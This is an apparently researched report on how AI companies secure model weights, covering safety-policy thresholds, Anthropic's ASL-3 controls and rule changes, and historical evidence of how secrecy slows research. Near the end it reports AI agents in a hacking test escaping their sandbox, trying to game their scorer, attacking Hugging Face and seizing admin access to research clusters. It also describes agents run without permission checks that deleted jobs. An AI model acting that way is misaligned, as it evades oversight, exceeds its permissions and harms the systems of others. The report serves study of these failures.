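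Waiting times for code review at ordinary software companies would be only a rough guide to how much review would slow AI researchers. A software developer usually asks for a review once a change works, and can start on something else while waiting. An AI researcher may run dozens of versions that will never become part of a product, and often needs the result of one to decide what to try next. The same delay could therefore slow the researcher much more, except in the confined environments where the SL5 draft allows unreviewed code.

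## What AI companies report doing

AI companies are in the best position to measure how many hours researchers lose to security, because they employ the researchers and have the access logs and review queues. They have published almost no such measurements. Their public documents mostly cover when they will strengthen security, which attackers they have in mind and, in less detail, which controls they use. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published the fullest account.

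### Security tied to what a model can do

Many leading developers have a frontier safety policy, a voluntary document that describes how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what protections it will apply based on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared 12 of these policies. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

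Companies usually set a capability threshold and require stronger protections for models that reach it. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, the company has to guard that model's weights more closely. Security therefore depends on the model, and a company can protect its older models more lightly.

The threshold that matters most to a laboratory's own work is the automation of AI research. Four companies define it quite differently.

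| Company | When a model crosses the threshold | Security that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | Research into extreme security, and records of all critical development work |
| OpenAI (2025) | High: it helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. Critical: it can improve itself without people | High: "appropriate security controls" during development. Critical: safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |
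| Google DeepMind (2025) | It has greatly accelerated AI progress, or it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | RAND's SL3 for the first and SL4 for the second, as recommendations |
| Microsoft (2025) | High: it can do several days of general work alone. Critical: it can automate AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | The risk rating informs the choice of protections |

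The companies also differ in how clearly they identify the attacker. OpenAI's phrase "appropriate security controls" could refer to protection against a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Google DeepMind's reference to RAND's levels is much clearer, because each level is matched to a class of attacker. The AI company xAI said in 2025 that its security could stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state, but it did not tie this to any capability.

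### Who Anthropic's ASL-3 promise covers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but could no longer rule that out.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the ASL-3 security standard should make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it covers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state hackers whose broad methods don't target Anthropic in particular.

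It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with roughly ten other groups that have state-level resources and can devise new attacks. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term Anthropic defines by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them.

Example – Three people who want a copy of the weights

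An office manager at a company with ASL-3 protection has no access to the weights and cannot request it. A training engineer can request access for a few hours. A cloud provider's technician repairs the servers that hold the weights.

The company's promise covers theft by the office manager but not by the engineer, who would find it much easier. The engineer still needs a colleague's approval, so the company has a defence against this theft, though it does not promise that the defence will work. People disagree about whether the promise covers theft by the technician.

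### The ASL-3 controls

Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls for ASL-3 and described four in some detail. It considered only one of the four, a limit on outbound bandwidth, unusual and experimental.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the limit. To set it, engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which also helped them detect attacks. Over time, the company expected to lower the limit until a thief would struggle to copy a model out before being noticed, even after breaking into much of the network. The limit was also a step towards moving the weights to an isolated network, if that became necessary. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and did not publish the figure, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

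The second control is two-person approval. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get another person's approval at the time. Access expires automatically, so few people have it at any moment and the security team has less activity to watch. The SL5 draft goes further by requiring one of the two approvers to be a specially vetted custodian.

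The third is a list of approved software for employees' devices, which Anthropic credits with blocking "less sophisticated malware". The fourth is a set of rules for changing code in the places that hold model weights and security systems. Some changes need extra reviews, every change needs a cryptographic signature, and named teams own the most critical parts.

### How Anthropic tried to spare its engineers

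Anthropic's clearest description of how it tried to limit the burden concerns code review. Its model, Claude, helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and small corrections that engineers make to changes a reviewer has already approved. A researcher who fixes one line in an approved change therefore might not have to wait for a person to reread the whole change. An attacker could try to write code that misleads the model, but the most sensitive files presumably still get more human attention.

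In October 2024, Anthropic had a similar plan to give researchers convenient tools that did not need direct access to the weights, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers do not need to ask for approval when such tools can answer their questions. The plan also included several clearance levels for employees and strict limits on who could see training techniques, which would have added to the burden.

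Anthropic stated in 2025 that the code rules did not significantly reduce engineers' speed. In a February 2026 post explaining a rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no waiting times, survey results or comparison of output before and after. The statements suggest that ASL-3 did not bring research to a halt, and Anthropic went on releasing leading models. But "reasonable" could describe a loss of either 5% or 20% of researchers' time.

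Staffing is the only cost reported with a number. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that the company had set. This figure doesn't include the time that other employees spend complying with security requirements.

### Changes since May 2025

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists ten controls that protect the weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog. The bandwidth limit, two-person approval and the approved-software list are all still there. Others include:

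- restrictions on where in the cloud staff can store the weights
- hourly logins for accounts with special privileges
- rejection of privileged commands from unapproved locations.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version and didn't say which six controls they applied to. Readers know that most of the controls have some limitation, but not whether the limitations are minor exceptions or serious gaps. Anthropic has a good reason for the redaction, because publishing a gap would help attackers, but the redaction is also convenient for the company.

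The policy now also requires a public "roadmap" of safety goals. One goal was to build a small prototype of Anthropic's main research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks, and to study the effect on productivity. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed and revised goals, records that Anthropic moved the first phase's deadline from 15 May 2026 to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements first. Anthropic also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

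By October the company was more positive. On its roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments, was running real workloads in them to test how much productivity it would lose, and planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had put little effort into corresponding physical security. It had also started adding signatures to all the text its models generate internally, to help detect tampering with a model. So far the signatures had caught one harmless glitch.

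Anthropic has published no productivity figures from the prototypes. Such figures would be the closest thing yet to a measurement of how much SL5-style isolation slows AI research, although they would cover only a small test environment without the locked rooms and escorts.

Anthropic's next large goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added physical security at data centres to this work because it is building more of its own.

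### OpenAI's closed projects

OpenAI tightened access inside the company as well. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved much of its most valuable technology onto isolated systems, required fingerprint scans for some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them. It had also divided sensitive work into "tents", projects that members could discuss only with each other. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the o1 tent before discussing the model in a shared office.

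People who knew the company told the newspaper that the system made some jobs harder at first, because a person had access to either everything or nothing. Managers later gave people access to the parts they needed. This suggests that some of the difficulty of compartmentalization comes from badly drawn boundaries, and that a company can reduce that part with practice. But the account relies on a few anonymous sources, none of whom estimated the time lost.

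Anthropic has made a smaller change in the same direction. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have ordinary clearance. The company said it made the change because it was growing and some information had become too sensitive to share with everyone. The change also means fewer employees can notice when a public report leaves out something important.

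### How Anthropic's promises have changed

Anthropic publishes a record of each change to its policy and the reason for it, so readers can follow its security promises over time. The table is based on the record in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and its post on the February rewrite.

| Date | Change to the security promises | Anthropic's explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced specific ASL-3 measures with an overall standard; stated which attackers it covers | Measures must adapt as knowledge improves | Vaguer about measures, clearer about attackers |
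| October 2024 | Dropped protection against distillation from ASL-2, the level below | Models at that level are not yet dangerous enough | Looser |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes | To clarify when a model needs more than ASL-3 | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, where it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones | These insiders add little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses | Looser |
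| February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry | One company cannot meet the highest levels alone | Looser for future models, with more reporting |

The most contested change is the one Anthropic made in May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards) than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so excluding them would barely change the risk.

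That reasoning is plausible if the thief keeps the model private, but weaker if the thief posts the weights online, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded copy. When a company narrows a promise just before it takes effect, outsiders also cannot tell whether it changed its mind about the danger or found that it could not comply. The blogger thezvi (2026) discussed Anthropic's rule changes more generally in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and argued that a company should need much stronger reasons to revise its rules in response to a pending event, and should accept some real disadvantages to keep them.

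In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 for stronger models, specifically those that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons or that automate AI research. For the biological weapons case, Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover targeted attacks by states. It said it could not commit on its own to following the industry recommendations, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

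There are exceptions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its close competitors have strong protections, but a company will rarely know that much about its competitors' security.

The gap between the plan and the recommendation could matter soon, because Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will be able to automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027.

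### Naming an outcome or listing controls

Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer lists the controls that future models will need. The company found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, including which attackers the developer can stop. Older rules support this view, since merchants had to keep changing their passwords for years after NIST advised against it. Anthropic's bandwidth limit also supports it, because few people would have listed that control in 2023 and a better one could replace it.

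Critics reply that nobody can check a promise of this kind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. An auditor can check a log to see whether two people approved each request for the weights, but can't assess the strength of an argument that way.

Another advantage of lists is that they create pressure inside the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, says the original aim was to give managers a strong reason to finish certain protections by ruling out training a more capable model until they were ready. Public goals create less pressure, because a company can miss one and carry on. When Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks, for instance, it only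 had to publish an explanation.

The policy partly addresses the critics' concerns. Anthropic has to describe its current protections in a risk report every three to six months, and then either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. Outsiders can compare the description with the next report. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether the protections work. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report when a model passes the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits important information. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, has also been able to require an outside review of all or part of a report, though the result may stay private.

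GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, welcomed the reports and roadmaps in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but pointed out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain promises it won't fulfil. It also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own without adding similar reports.

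A company could combine the two approaches by promising an outcome for several years, publishing the controls it currently uses to achieve that outcome, and paying an outside assessor to test them. This would work much like a NIST control with a parameter.

### Where companies stand on RAND's scale

Public estimates of AI companies' security levels are based on the companies' own statements and on reasoning about their suppliers. None of the estimates described here comes from an independent attempt to steal a frontier model.

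According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it cannot reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown flaws, and claimed that no other frontier developer can either. That would place the whole industry below SL4, RAND's level for standard state operations. Anthropic knows its own defences well but has less basis for judging its competitors, and it benefits if readers think nobody does better.

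ASL-3 is closer to RAND's SL3, but Anthropic promises less protection against insiders than SL3 requires. SL3 should stop insiders who have real access, while ASL-3 doesn't cover threats from anyone who can reach systems that process the weights. Anthropic's practices may still meet SL3, since two-person approval and monitoring both work against insiders.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post from November 2025, argues that Anthropic probably could not stop a team of spies at a cloud provider. Anthropic keeps its weights on computers that belong to other companies, so the weights can be no safer than those companies make them. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, and the post argues that this should include a team at a cloud provider, who could get to the machines.

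The answer depends on who counts as an insider. The post's author thinks Anthropic treats the providers' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, which would put the executives outside the promise. The author believes this defines "insider" too broadly. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and code review by several people. Without test results from the data centres, outsiders cannot tell whether these controls would stop a determined team. Confidential computing on the providers' machines could make the question less important.

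The incentive to steal weights may also be growing. Anthropic's August report notes that as companies verify customers more carefully and make it harder to copy a model through its answers, theft becomes a more attractive way to get a model without safeguards. New data centres, some with less mature security, give attackers more targets. A company could therefore become less secure even if it kept every control it had in 2025.

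### Failures that companies did not notice

A company can report only what it knows. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors rate and test its models. The filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access during that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught.

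In the month the gap began, Anthropic published its ASL-3 report, which puts these filters at the centre of its protections against misuse. The filters do not protect the weights, but the case shows how a company can sincerely report a control that is missing from part of its systems.

Anthropic's internal monitoring also has gaps. In one case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company learned of them from the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic now aims to have central records of all critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them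 for signs of theft or sabotage.

Admissions like these are probably among the most reliable parts of a company's account, since it gains little by inventing them, but its reassuring statements need outside support. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The company has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could help independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Evaluators with such access could test the controls on the weights and read the approval logs to see how long researchers wait.

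## What secrecy has cost research in other fields

Few measurements exist from AI companies, so the closest evidence of how much security hinders research comes from fields with a longer record of secrecy. An ideal study would impose strict security rules on half of a set of similar research groups and compare the two halves' output and leaks, but no such study appears to exist. The nearest substitute is evidence on inventions that the US government kept secret during the Second World War. Nuclear weapons research is more like the work of an AI laboratory, but the evidence about it is mostly testimony.

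### Inventions kept secret in wartime

From July 1940, the US Patent Office could suspend a patent application and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 they could go to prison for up to two years if they disobeyed. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders on inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted most of them on 30 November 1945.

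In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) used that shared end date to measure the effects of secrecy. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy holds back later inventors, the effect should be larger for the 1940 inventions. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions, which later patents would have cited more often anyway. Gross also checked about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed but not kept secret, and found no similar pattern.

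| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did fewer later inventions build on secret ones? | Secret patents from early and late in the war, each set against ordinary patents of the same type and year | Outside the government's research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940 |
| Did companies leave the affected fields? | Companies with larger and smaller shares of secret applications | For every 10 percentage points more of a company's applications that were secret, its chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 fell by about 2.7 points |
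| Did products reach the market later? | New chemical terms from secret and other patents, in the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont | Almost no terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, against about 10% of the others; no significant difference in 1949 |
| Did the secrets get into print? | New technical words from secret and other patents, in books and later patents | No difference before 1945, then a sharp rise in words from secret patents |

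The loss of follow-on work was mostly temporary. Inventions kept secret for less time were cited more often by patents filed three to four years later, but the gap then faded. Secrecy mainly affected whether later patents cited an invention at all. Gross found no effect on an invention's chance of becoming heavily cited, so later inventors may have built on the most influential ideas despite the delay.

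Companies working for the government's wartime research office showed no detectable loss of citations, and neither did companies overall. The office's contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers, and they had the government as a customer. Gross's data cannot show which of these explains the contractors' result. If it was the permission to share, an AI laboratory could reduce the harm secrecy does to research by giving teams an approved way to share.

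The measures have other weaknesses. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so a citation shows that two inventions were related, not that one inventor learned from the other. Citations also appeared on patents only from 1947, too late to capture the earliest follow-on work. A company that patented less might have been inventing less or keeping its inventions as trade secrets. Gross considers a cut in research more likely because small companies reacted most strongly, and he would expect large ones to react more if companies were only switching to trade secrets. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, so the loss to the whole economy may have been small.

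The result on leakage suggests that the orders, along with other wartime security, kept new technology out of print. It doesn't show whether they stopped espionage, because a foreign agent who copied a secret application would have sent it home, leaving no trace in American books.

### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

Gross's analysis excluded patents that came out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because most of them stayed secret after 1945. The project is still the best-known example used to argue both for and against compartmentalization.

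General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, wrote in a 1962 memoir that each person should know everything needed for the job and nothing else. He believed this rule improved efficiency as well as security, because it kept people working on their own tasks. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the rule had slowed the work, because nobody could combine two facts that were known to separate groups.

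Szilard did not oppose secrecy in general. Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, mention an early dispute with Enrico Fermi in which Szilard wanted to withhold results on nuclear chain reactions from outsiders. His later complaint was about barriers between colleagues, which can do a different kind of damage from a ban on publishing.

In a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman gave the most specific account of how secrecy slowed work on the Manhattan Project. A group of young technicians at Los Alamos, the project's bomb design laboratory, ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them, they completed nine in three months. They began to work at night and invented better methods.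 Their rate rose ninefold, but Feynman had also taken charge of the group, which may explain part of the increase, and he was recalling the figures 30 years later.

Compartmentalization could endanger people as well as slow their work. Feynman also described workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant who did not know that uranium dissolved in water could start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry metal. They stored it in ways that risked an accident until Los Alamos sent someone to explain.

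Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow much freer discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos. In return, the scientists accepted a remote, fenced site and censorship of their mail. Several people there spied for the Soviet Union anyway, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. Fuchs knew the plutonium bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed its design.

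The most damaging leaks came from the site with the most open discussion, which a supporter of Groves could cite in defense of compartmentalization. But Fuchs worked on the bomb's design and would have needed much of the leaked information under any rule. Compartmentalization was stricter at Oak Ridge, but it did little to restrict another spy, George Koval, because his radiation safety job took him around the site.

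None of this shows how much time the project lost to the rule. Compartmentalization did not prevent success, since the project produced a bomb within three years of Groves's appointment, but no similar project ran without it for comparison. Baker and Hamilton, while investigating a serious failure, concluded that the laboratories had "on the whole" managed the tension between science and secrecy well for decades.

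### The weapons laboratories around 2000

Two scandals led to tighter security at the Department of Energy's laboratories. In 1999 Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, was suspected of giving nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and the case ended when he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information. In 2000, two hard drives holding nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. Many of the department's new rules also applied to laboratories that did no classified work.

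Baker and Hamilton, two former members of Congress, interviewed dozens of people about the missing drives and sent out a questionnaire. They reported a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity at Los Alamos, but gave no figures for output before and after. The American Institute of Physics quotes them as blaming the Lee case and a recent fire as well as the drives. Scientists who had been through a fire and an FBI investigation might have been demoralized even if the rules had not changed.

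The evidence on recruitment has a similar problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reported that more people were turning down jobs at Los Alamos and that computer scientists were leaving in "a real exodus". It attributed the departures to better pay in the private sector, then near the peak of the dot-com boom. Tighter security may have made those offers more tempting, but nobody compared Los Alamos with a similar employer whose rules hadn't changed.

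The department also set up the Commission on Science and Security, a 19-member body led by the former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, to examine all its laboratories. In 2002 the commission concluded that the department's policies risked harming both its security and its science. Scientists and security staff agreed that secrets needed protection and that researchers needed outside contacts, but disagreed about what to protect and how much. The department had no way to weigh a new rule against the harm it would do to research. Its security system also relied heavily on paper, which created unnecessary work.

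US export rules can treat telling a foreign colleague about a sensitive technology as an export, even inside the United States. Hamre's *Science and Security at Risk*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that laboratory staff were cutting back on international work because nobody had clearly defined "sensitive" and they feared breaking the law. However, foreign students' share of staff at the unclassified laboratories rose from 16% to 19% between 1996 and 2000. This does not suggest a general departure of foreign talent, although the figures end before the newest rules could have had much effect.

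The commission's main proposal was to base security on risk. Hamre compared sensitive work to a few "islands" in an "ocean" of open research, and argued that trying to guard the whole ocean would leave the islands poorly protected. The commission also recommended:

- making each laboratory's director responsible for both science and security
- giving scientists a part in writing security policy
- letting directors decide when foreign visitors to unclassified work need advance screening
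- using polygraph (lie detector) tests mainly for investigations and only sparingly to screen staff
- replacing vague labels for unclassified information with clearly defined controls
- leaving room for judgement in the "zero tolerance" policy on security mistakes.

Baker and Hamilton went further on zero tolerance and wanted to abolish it, so that staff could report mistakes without fearing excessive punishment.

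These reviews drew on people with wide experience of classified work, but some groups in the debate had an interest in openness. The American Physical Society, which represents physicists, warned in 2001 that routine polygraph tests would seriously damage morale at the weapons laboratories. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) acknowledged serious risks but dealt mostly with the benefits of openness.

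The Department of Energy reported that it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics. Witkowsky, the commission's director, wrote in a summary, *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*, that it was too early to measure the results. The argument about foreign staff has continued, and in February 2025 a Senate committee held a hearing on the risks of employing people from certain countries at the laboratories.

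### The Los Alamos shutdown of 2004

In July 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing, and a week later a laser partially blinded a student. The director suspended almost all work on 16 July. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how managers sorted 384 activities by risk and restarted them in stages.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all had resumed |
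|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | February 2005 |

Some critical work continued throughout under special supervision, and the last of it returned to normal in May 2005.

Thousands of people at Los Alamos stopped normal work to search for disks that had never existed. Someone had created inventory numbers for the disks, and employees later falsified records to hide the error. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, the mystery might have ended quickly if two employees had taken an inventory before signing the inventory sheet.

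The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, about 6% of its annual operating costs. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees it, gave an upper limit of $370 million, or about 19%. GAO judged that neither figure was accurate. The laboratory had estimated lost time with a formula instead of recording hours, and had left out many support costs. NNSA had counted a whole unit as stopped until its last activity resumed, even if most of its staff were back at work.

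The effect on research was uneven. The loss is hard to value because scientists who could not do experiments wrote papers and caught up on other work. A design review for a submarine warhead was three months late, and repairs to a major X-ray facility fell six months behind. Visiting researchers lost at least 135 days of use of the laboratory's powerful magnets. According to their managers, almost all the most important programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005. Some recovered by cancelling tests or leaving less time to analyse results, so a project could meet its deadline with less evidence.

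The total is not the cost of the security scare alone, because the shutdown also dealt with a series of accidents. Reviewers identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, including about 430 that staff had to fix before restarting. The laboratory also cut its stock of classified disks and drives from about 35,000 to 20,000.

The department's other sites had a narrower suspension, which covered only work with certain classified disks and drives. Almost all of them resumed within six weeks, and the sites reported a combined cost of $13.2 million. They used different accounting methods and did not have Los Alamos's safety problems, but the difference from Los Alamos suggests that a laboratory should first stop only the activity in question.

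Security at the weapons laboratories later improved. Lab Manager reported that a National Academies review found the laboratories' safety and security systems no longer needed special attention and urged NNSA to reduce the administrative burden.

### Lessons for AI laboratories

Hamre's argument for guarding islands applies well to AI laboratories. The SL5 draft is consistent with it in putting its strictest rules on code in small weight enclaves, but not in requiring escorts for most people throughout a Red Zone. The 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos shows why a company should start recording lost time before it introduces a rule. Los Alamos estimated that reconstructing its time records from October 2004 onwards would take more than 16,000 staff hours. An AI laboratory could log each request and approval automatically from the first day.

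How a company treats mistakes also matters. An engineer who expects to lose their job over a misplaced drive has a reason to hide the loss, even though reporting it early might let colleagues find the drive the same afternoon. A company can still punish people who falsify records.

Gross's results are harder to apply to AI. Secrecy kept wartime inventors from patenting their inventions and often from selling them, but an AI company can keep a training method secret and still sell access to the resulting model. Competitors and university researchers may lose the most from this secrecy, and the company may welcome that. Barriers between its own teams would hurt the company directly, but Gross did not measure their effects.

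A nuclear weapons designer had few other places to do the same work, but an AI researcher at a private company who dislikes compartments or travel limits can join a competitor. A company that tightened its rules alone might therefore lose people it would keep if every laboratory had to follow the same rules.

AI research also moves faster. Suppose an approval process delays the spread of a new method inside a company by two months. If the method stays useful for ten years, the company loses less than 2% of the method's useful life. If competitors will match it in six months, the company loses a third. The same speed can make secrecy easier, because the company has to keep the method secret for only six months.

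As AI models do more of the research, the findings about morale and recruitment may matter less, while delays may matter more because models may still have to wait for human reviewers. During a shutdown like the one in 2004, researchers could still write papers, but the chips running the agents might sit idle. The company could calculate that loss accurately from its computer logs.

AI could also help with Szilard's problem. A company could give one closely guarded model access to every team's work and have it alert two researchers when their results should be combined. But the model would have access to more information than Fuchs did, and an intruder who gained control of it could get every team's secrets at once.

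## What thefts and break-ins show about access rules

Three recent cases involved an employee, a supplier and a developer's own AI agents. In each, someone or something used access that the company had deliberately granted. The cases are therefore most useful for judging rules about what people and programs can do once they have access.

### The Google engineer

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding stole thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the infrastructure around them, for the benefit of China. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department called this the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China.

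Ding copied the pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Ding then stayed at Google for at least seven more months.

Limits on who could open the files would have helped only if Ding had access to more files than the job required. NIST's catalogue separates rules on where information may be sent from rules on who may see it, and in this case an employee could move confidential files to a private account.

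The SL5 draft's bandwidth limit would not have prevented this theft. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes, which would take ten minutes to send at 10 kilobytes a second. The draft's isolated network would have been more useful because it has no connection to a personal cloud account, so Ding would have needed another route, such as a removable drive.

The draft also requires an insider threat programme that brings together security, legal and human resources staff. A US official said that Ding was pursuing ventures aligned with the Chinese government while stealing the secrets. A rule requiring staff to report second jobs relies on their honesty, but a team that knew about both Ding's outside ventures and the uploads would have had a much stronger reason to investigate than one that knew only about the uploads.

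### The restricted Mythos model

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents it had seen.

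One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew about from an earlier leak at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the group had affected its core systems or gained access beyond the supplier's environment. On this account, the group could use the model but did not obtain its weights. But it had bypassed the selection process that was Anthropic's main protection against misuse.

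Public reports do not show whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos or only other Anthropic systems. If the contractor had permission to use Mythos, the weakness was in how the supplier supervised its staff. If the contractor did not, the system should have rejected the account even if the group guessed the model's location correctly. Either way, a company should assume that outsiders will learn where its models are and how it names them.

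Under the SL5 draft, a company could not have shared a covered model with partners in this way, because the isolated network has no outside connections. That would have prevented this incident but also stopped the partners from using the model to find flaws in their own software.

### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It switched off some of the usual safeguards and put each AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an OpenAI-hosted package store that could reach the internet.

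The agents used the store to message each other and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

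The agents were trying to cheat, mainly by learning how the automated scorer worked, because many had tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents already knew how to produce the correct answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. The attack gained them nothing because the scorer made no such check.

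According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production workers at Hugging Face (the programs that process users' datasets), collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They got in partly by using login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company had found no tampering with its public models.

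On 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and to credentials for the service that stores its secrets. Agents running a different model had found a signing key and other tools that earlier agents had left in the package store. The access those earlier agents had gained remained after their tests ended.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

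- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that it did not need to stop.
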